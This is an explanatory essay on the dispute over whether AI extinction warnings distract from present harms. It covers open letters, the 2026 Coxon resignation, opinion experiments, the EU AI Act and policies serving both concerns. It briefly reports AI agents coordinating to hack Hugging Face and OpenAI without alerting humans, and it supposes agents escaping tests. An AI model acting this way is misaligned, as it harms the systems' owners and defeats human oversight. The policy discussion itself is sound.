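The dispute took its present form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but also whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. It proposed, among other measures, legal liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

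The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four replied on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with the proposal for watermarks, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed it. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as companies exploiting workers and taking people's data. This is a little harsh, since the letter mentions propaganda and jobs, though mostly as future problems. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it makes software seem responsible for harm when the people who build it are. This objection would stand even if attention were unlimited, because it concerns whom the public blames.

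The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went through the letter point by point in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger, they named a version that was already hurting people:

- The letter warned of floods of propaganda, but people were already trusting software that makes mistakes. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
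- The letter warned of the end of all jobs, but companies were already using artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.
- The letter warned of losing control of civilisation, but users could already make almost any chatbot leak confidential details.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from such problems, though they gave no figures for the diversion. They also wrote that companies can gain from fear of misuse because it gives them an excuse to keep their models secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to find and fix the models' flaws.

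The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May, presented a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, the statement mentions no present harm from AI.

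*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website fast.ai, questioned whether the signatories believed their warning. It argued that company leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once and hand them over to governments. It also pointed out that the pandemic was still going on and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat.

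In June *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

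### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument returned on a much larger scale in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, agreed with him and estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down enough for people to keep oversight of AI.

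*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, an article in *The Nation*, argues that the worst danger is AI that does exactly what its owners want. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. He also reported that the army used automated systems to track these people to their homes and bombed them there, usually at night and with their families present. The article argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about uses like this. But it also calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and recommends nationalising AI companies, so it is urging the public to worry about obedient AI as well as runaway AI.

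The British magazine Prospect reported two more versions of the complaint. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, wrote that regulators who build rules around a "future fantasy" neglect the hard work of governing today's technology. Bender criticised reporters for believing people from the industry, whether they promise utopia or predict doom, while ignoring critics or treating them as token sceptics. On Bender's account, extinction warnings draw attention away from critics as well as from other topics.

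Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but think AGI gets far too much attention and money. They blame the longtermist calculation, in which no injustice to living people can outweigh even a 1% chance of extinction. They also think this reasoning suits companies. Rules against discrimination would cost companies money now, while the risk of extinction doesn't threaten their profits, which will continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if everyone dies.

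Their criticism applies best to a donor who compares all causes on a single scale, and less well to Coefficient Giving, which keeps separate budgets partly because it doubts that such a scale exists. As an example of political influence, they cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the foundation had access to a senator's office, but not that the senators spent less time on discrimination as a result.

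Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the Coxon affair in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they make AI safety worse. The two popular opinions they saw were that the people raising the alarm were right or that those people were lying. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations since 2009, most of which governments never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make existing dangers such as pandemics worse, but they object to treating these as problems to solve by aligning AI systems. They also reject longtermism.

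To show that the media favour extinction over better-grounded concerns, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two news stories. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that, earlier in the summer, swarms of OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. Narayanan and Kapoor say the hacks got orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation. So a prediction of extinction can attract far more coverage than a real security failure. But the prediction can't have taken that coverage away, because the hacks had failed to interest the public before Coxon resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this was because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have drawn attention to the hacks, since Texas Public Radio told its audience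 about them while explaining the debate that Coxon had set off.

Some politicians also used the alarm to talk about other harms. That month Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, both called for restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence. But according to *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026) in The Irish Times, he also spoke about tens of millions of lost jobs, young people's dependence on chatbots, declining reading skills, mass surveillance and threats to elections.

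### Whether AI companies gain from the fear

Critics on both the left and the right say that fear of AI serves the companies that build it. The radical writer Richard Seymour says the threat is inflated and calls it a form of corporate hype. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, says Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation that would protect established firms from competition. The *Nature* editors, by contrast, expected the warnings to weaken the case for regulation.

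Coxon had little to gain. He told the news site Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its staff own no shares until they have stayed for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. The blogger thezvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing their fears in public, which would be odd if the companies wanted to spread those fears. OpenAI also delayed its stock market listing until 2027 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns.

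Much of the industry opposes the warnings. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of the online attacks on people who warn about AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown. If extinction warnings reliably protected AI companies from regulation, fewer of their leaders would oppose the warnings. This evidence doesn't rule out that a company might prefer rules about future superintelligence to rules about the products it sells today.

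### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, divided into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant. They also preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

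Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about those separately. In Study 3, they asked 4,800 Americans about all three.

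The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The figures below are the changes in those ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
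|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get some low p-values by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards.

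Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the one in Study 1 is significant. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value for that drop is 0.051, which is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to ignore the result. Losing a job may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same headlines seemed to make immediate risks look more likely, though that increase could easily be chance. If a person's ratings for likelihood and impact both started at 7, the two changes would lower their product only from 49 to about 48.

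Study 3 had more participants and found no drop in impact. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, and a fall of 0.42 is well outside that. Study 3 also differed in ways that might matter, since it included no Britons and its participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome instead of just one. Overall, the evidence suggests that extinction headlines have little or no effect on how seriously people take immediate harms.

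In Study 3, participants also thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read, but they rated the impact of both about the same. Few people can believe that misinformation would be as bad as extinction, so the ten-point scale probably measures the size of a harm poorly.

These experiments test only part of the distraction claim. Participants answered just after reading, so the results don't show what months of news coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk a 10, while editors and legislators have limited space and time. The distraction claim is largely about the choices editors and politicians make, but Hoes and Gilardi decided what each group would read and didn't measure newsroom space, budgets or laws. A politician like the one Richards describes could still forget about biased mortgages after hearing about extinction, even if voters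 remain worried about both.

### Laws, grants and web searches after the 2023 letters

The actions of governments and funders in 2023 give some evidence on these points. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

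The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, fits the distraction claim better. Three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. A conference has a fixed number of sessions, so some that would have gone to present harms probably went to extinction instead. The organisers argued that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

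Funders kept supporting groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

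Google searches also give little sign of distraction. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In a simple model meant to separate the effect of extinction news from the general growth of interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk is associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other associations are too weak to distinguish from zero.

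ChatGPT had made everything about AI more prominent, so none of these figures rules out that work on present harms would have gained money and interest even faster without the extinction warnings. But the figures do make it unlikely that the warnings caused a collapse in support.

### What worries people and what moves them

Opinion polls can seem to show both that the public fears AI and that it hardly cares. Pollsters distinguish concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a problem, from salience, which is how high they rank it among other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in Gallup polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI or the advance of technology as the most important issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain,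 France, Germany and Poland. Most were worried about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%), but people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Coxon's posts changed the ranking somewhat. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's salience rose as much in the week of the dispute as in the whole previous year, but it still reached only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% that it would cause widespread job loss within ten years. So even at the height of the publicity about extinction, more voters expected widespread job losses than expected a threat to humanity's survival. If AI's rise in the ranking drew attention away from anything, it may have been from issues unrelated to AI.

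Extinction is also a weak theme for persuading people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so nobody could call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

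A British trial gave a similar result. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act, according to the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post also reports that the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people.

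These tests seem to conflict with the reaction to Coxon, whose posts had more than 125 million views by Mint's count. But people can find a warning gripping without acting on it. A line of text in a survey also has less force than a researcher giving up his job. And public opinion may have changed since the tests, which both took place before he resigned.

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, and they advise others with the same aim to campaign about jobs and children. They point out that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. If so few people were looking for information about regulation before then, extinction warnings can't have drawn much public interest away from it.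 Campaigning about jobs and children would also give present harms more publicity.

Warnings of extinction can take up politicians' time. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, used to struggle to get meetings in Congress. After Coxon resigned, Soares arranged to see one representative and about six came, asking how much time was left and what to do. Those members can't spend the same hour on bias in mortgage lending. It is unknown whether they would otherwise have spent it on AI at all, and this is still the largest gap in the evidence.

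### Whether a small chance of catastrophe deserves discussion

Some people reject the choice between the two worries because they think that addressing either one helps with the other. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the extinction statement, answer its critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* by arguing that present and future harms share root causes. One is the unsolved problem of alignment. For example, a health system meant its software to give care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on black patients, so the software discriminated against them. Another cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing products before testing them properly. A journalist who explains either cause well therefore informs readers about both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan accept, though, that the two kinds sometimes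 require different work.

Price agrees that people should care about both, and adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. He calls this "big bang, low bar". The same principle explains why hospitals admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy. Sending home one patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than examining several who aren't.

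Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, the expected loss from a danger that would kill everyone is 800 deaths.

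Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that managers often have to decide on rough expert judgement. The second is a form of the fanaticism problem, in which a big enough imagined disaster could rule out almost anything, however unlikely the disaster is. Price accepts that this is a problem in general but denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He objects that the editors of *Nature* dismissed those experts without the expertise to be sure they were wrong, though he doesn't claim that the experts are right. He thinks that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

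This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle how much of the discussion extinction should get. A minister could accept Price's principle, ask for a thorough briefing on extinction, and spend the rest of the year on mortgages and hiring. The right share of the minister's time depends on how large the risk is and what the government could do about it, and most people who argue about distraction disagree about those two questions. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see almost any time spent on it as wasted, while someone who puts it at 10% will not. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to Price's standard than the *Nature* editorial did, because they set out to answer the arguments for existential risk instead of asking people to stop talking about it.

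## Acting on both concerns without a common scale

A minister who can't decide how to divide the year between extinction risk and biased mortgage decisions could look for laws that people worried about either would support. The two groups would have to agree on what the law should contain, but not on how many unfair rejections equal one death. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term borrowed from constitutional law. People back the same policy for different reasons and leave the argument about those reasons for later. Worldview diversification gives each set of values its own budget, whereas this approach has people with different values work for the same measure.

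### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

For example, countries with very different religions and philosophies could accept the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without settling where rights come from.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for using such an agreement. The disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because no decisive answer is likely soon or because people lack the time to work through it. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to solve. The dispute over AI seems to meet the first condition, since specialists' estimates of the danger from misaligned AI range from under 5% to over 95%. Urgency is more debatable, and Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes it.

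They suggest four areas where the two communities could work together: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on surveillance and covert influence. For example, someone who wants to stop companies using surveillance to manipulate their customers today can vote for the same transparency rules as someone who fears that a future ruler could use the same tools to make one generation's values permanent.

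Their evidence that unity helps is historical. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and the meeting encouraged an open public debate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field. Three cases they chose themselves can't show that unity caused the successes. The missile scientists also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they agreed about much more than the two AI communities do.

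Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement like this can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying. Two groups that both want caution in publishing research might disagree about a model that no criminal has misused but that is far more capable than earlier ones. They also warn that a quick deal can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and produces no policy. Stix and Maas therefore recommend sticking to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

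Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* gives reasons to think that people working on present harms and people concerned with the long term could help each other. Those concerned with the long term should follow present problems, because the policies, research directions and partnerships that form in response could affect outcomes much later. People who work on present problems could use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans. For example, someone drafting a law on hiring software would want to know whether AI agents will soon conduct whole interviews, since rules written for CV filters might not cover such agents.

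An agreement that sets aside a dispute about the size of a risk may still fail because of the risk's politics, meaning who gains power, money or attention when people take it seriously. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is quite likely might still refuse to let AI companies help write the rules, while someone who thinks it very unlikely might welcome the regulation that fear of it brings. Better evidence could change either person's estimate without changing their politics. Emily Bender has argued that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms, partly because they are powerful newcomers who overlook years of work by critics of AI. A shared list of policies won't satisfy her if it gives those people more influence. The two groups might still agree on narrow measures such as compulsory audits.

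### Many smaller harms as one existential risk

Cooperation would be much easier if preventing present harms also reduced existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that it might. The usual account of extinction from AI has one decisive event, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goal takes over too quickly for anyone to stop it. Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken economies, governments and trust until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

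Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. People can no longer tell fake videos from genuine news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers can break in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that AI had already made unstable. Old disinformation turns people against each other, and governments busy with riots at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

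In the decisive account, a single system that can reach almost everything causes the disaster. In the accumulative account, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads because the parts depend on each other. None of these systems has to be superintelligent or have goals.

The step from disaster to permanent disaster is the hardest to believe. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But connections also let help spread, and the pandemic is evidence of resilience too, since most economies recovered even though few governments had prepared well.

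Kasirzadeh leaves the tipping points and the size of the risk to later research, and proposes computer simulations and better monitoring. If AI is weakening society, recovery from similar shocks should be getting slower. Researchers could compare how long different places take to restore power, reopen banks or settle a disputed election, and check whether places with more AI-made disinformation or more automated jobs take longer. They would have to rule out other causes, such as debt, and show that the harms do more damage together than separately, because otherwise there is little reason to expect a tipping point. Even then, they would have shown only that society is fragile, and it would take much more evidence to show that it could collapse permanently.

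To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of a severe global shock this century. A healthy society has a 0.2% chance of never recovering from it, while a society weakened by AI has a 1% chance. The accumulated harms then add 0.4 percentage points to existential risk. If removing all of them would cost $1 trillion, and every dollar removed an equal share, $1 million would cut the risk by 4 in a billion. That would save 32 living people in expectation, compared with 80 on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety and 200 for a health charity. But if the weakened society's chance of never recovering were 0.21%, the same grant would save only 0.4 people. If there is a tipping point, the shares would also be unequal, because money could achieve a great deal close to that point but almost nothing far from it.

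So under the theory, work on some present harms could count as AI safety work, but Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. In the 2040 story, protecting power grids matters a great deal, but hiring audits matter only if widespread discrimination would make people less willing to cooperate in a crisis.

The two kinds of existential risk also call for different policies. For a decisive event, Kasirzadeh wants central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She recommends both policies and equal research attention for each risk. But an equal split is a way of weighing the two risks, and she doesn't estimate the size of either to support it.

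### Separate tests in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both present harms and catastrophic risks. It gives each its own test and duties, which avoids comparing the two. The contents below come from the European Commission, and the dates from its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
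|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and apps that make sexual images of people without consent | Companies and users must not engage in them | February 2025 for eight; 2 December 2026 for sexual images |
| High-risk uses | Uses in sensitive areas, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
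| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI built into products such as lifts and toys | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models that can do many kinds of task and are very capable or widely used | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks | August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

A CV-sorting tool counts as high-risk because of how employers use it, however simple the software, while a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, regardless of how any one employer uses it. The two tests are separate, so a hiring tool can fail even if the model passes, and officials don't have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one loss of control.

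According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the systemic risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents, as well as manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The developer of an advanced model therefore can't address catastrophic risks and ignore people's rights. Further rules, in force since August, require chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to be labelled, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

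### Competition for staff and time

A law that contains both sets of duties still needs people to enforce them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems. This division limits how much the two concerns compete for staff, since a national inspector who checks hiring tools probably wouldn't otherwise be testing models for biological risk.

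But the division is less clear than it was. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office sole charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also made the Commission responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore has to watch consumer products as well as catastrophic risks.

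The office has few people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Swedish news site Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole office at about 145. It cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models and that this job probably needs more than 150. EU pay scales make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. The Commission was adding 38 staff in August, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Omnibus, calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

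With so few people, the Commission has to set priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that it must not devote all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control because they make headlines. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation, wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Both support the law but disagree about what its inspectors should do first, a question that an incompletely theorized agreement leaves open.

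In late August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security and outside testing, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Artists and writers need these summaries to find out whether a company has used their work. So the office didn't focus only on catastrophic risk, but neither set was mainly about discrimination.

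Job applicants will have to wait longer than planned for protection. The rules for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, six days before that date. The Parliament and Council say this was because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

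The evidence suggests that concern about catastrophic risk did not push discrimination aside. The same package banned apps that make sexual images without consent, which are a present harm. Critics of the delay mostly blame business. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups in which 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Both complaints are about the cost of the rules to companies, and neither weighs discrimination in hiring against the risk of extinction.

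The delay may also last longer than 16 months for some products. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned in April that a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its maker changes it substantially. That gives companies a reason to release such systems early and then leave them unchanged, even if a change would make them fairer.

### Which measures serve both aims

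Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that work on one kind of risk mostly helps with the other. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new dangers instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe brings money and support from people who would not normally campaign about privacy or discrimination. The hardest step, they say, is getting AI onto the political agenda, and quarrels between people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophe make that harder.

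Their clearest example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. The same tests can show whether a model produces abuse, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains. Audits can also address both concerns if the law gives inspectors access to a company's systems, but the two kinds of audit require different skills. An inspector looking for bias compares results for different groups of people, while one looking for dangerous abilities tries to draw out behaviour that the model may not normally show. Even if one law grants access for both, each audit still needs funding.

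Incident reporting could also serve both aims, depending on what counts as an incident. If companies must report only serious injuries or losses, the regulator will hear about a medical system that harmed patients. It may not hear about AI agents that broke out of a test and did no lasting damage, although such an escape could be the best warning of loss of control. A rule that covers near misses would be better for preventing catastrophes, but it would produce many more reports for a small staff to read.

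Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works best for harms of moderate size. Tokson and colleagues expect liability for self-driving cars to encourage careful testing more widely. But a company worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it, and nobody could sue after an extinction. To make liability deter catastrophes, legislators would need to add measures such as compulsory insurance or penalties for near misses.

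The aims conflict more directly over other measures. Laws on immediate harms might discourage open-source AI, which is hard to regulate, and Tokson and colleagues count this as an advantage. Anyone can download an openly released model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. But open release also lets outside researchers look for bias without the company's permission, and secrecy about models was one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints. Open release can cause present harms too, since people can use an open image model to make sexual images of their classmates. The Omnibus partly addresses this problem by calling only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system.

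The two concerns can also conflict over monitoring users. Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, 100 of whom want to build a biological weapon. A program that reads everyone's conversations catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It flags about 100,000 innocent people, or over 1,100 for each dangerous one it catches. The program may be worthwhile if it prevents a pandemic, but every user loses privacy, and police might treat the people it flags as suspects. It also poses a problem for longtermists, because the surveillance that stops a terrorist could help a dictator stay in power. Stix and Maas's agreement on limiting surveillance might not hold in this case.

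Even among present harms, preventing one can conflict with preventing another. To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects as sensitive data. The Omnibus lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Legislators wrote this rule without a common unit for privacy and fairness, though someone will have to judge what "strictly necessary" means.

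Whether to slow AI development is harder to settle with safeguards. Suppose AI is about to prevent 1% of the world's 62 million deaths a year. A six-month pause would result in about 310,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 26,000. A government could try to avoid the choice by pausing only the most powerful general models and letting specialised medical systems continue. But if finding cures depends on the general models, the government has to decide how many deaths to accept for a given reduction in risk.

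A critic can accept most of Tokson and colleagues' argument but reply that it applies mainly when a legislature first takes up AI. Officials must then write the tests, recruit inspectors and set deadlines, and each of those decisions can favour one concern over the other. The AI Act is close to the comprehensive law that Tokson and colleagues want, yet its hiring rules were postponed while its model rules went ahead. A broad law may also unite its opponents, since companies that dislike liability can join those that dislike model testing. Tokson and colleagues could fairly reply that without a broad law there might have been no hiring rules to postpone. That is a good argument for passing the law, but it doesn't help the AI Office decide which concern its next inspector should work on.
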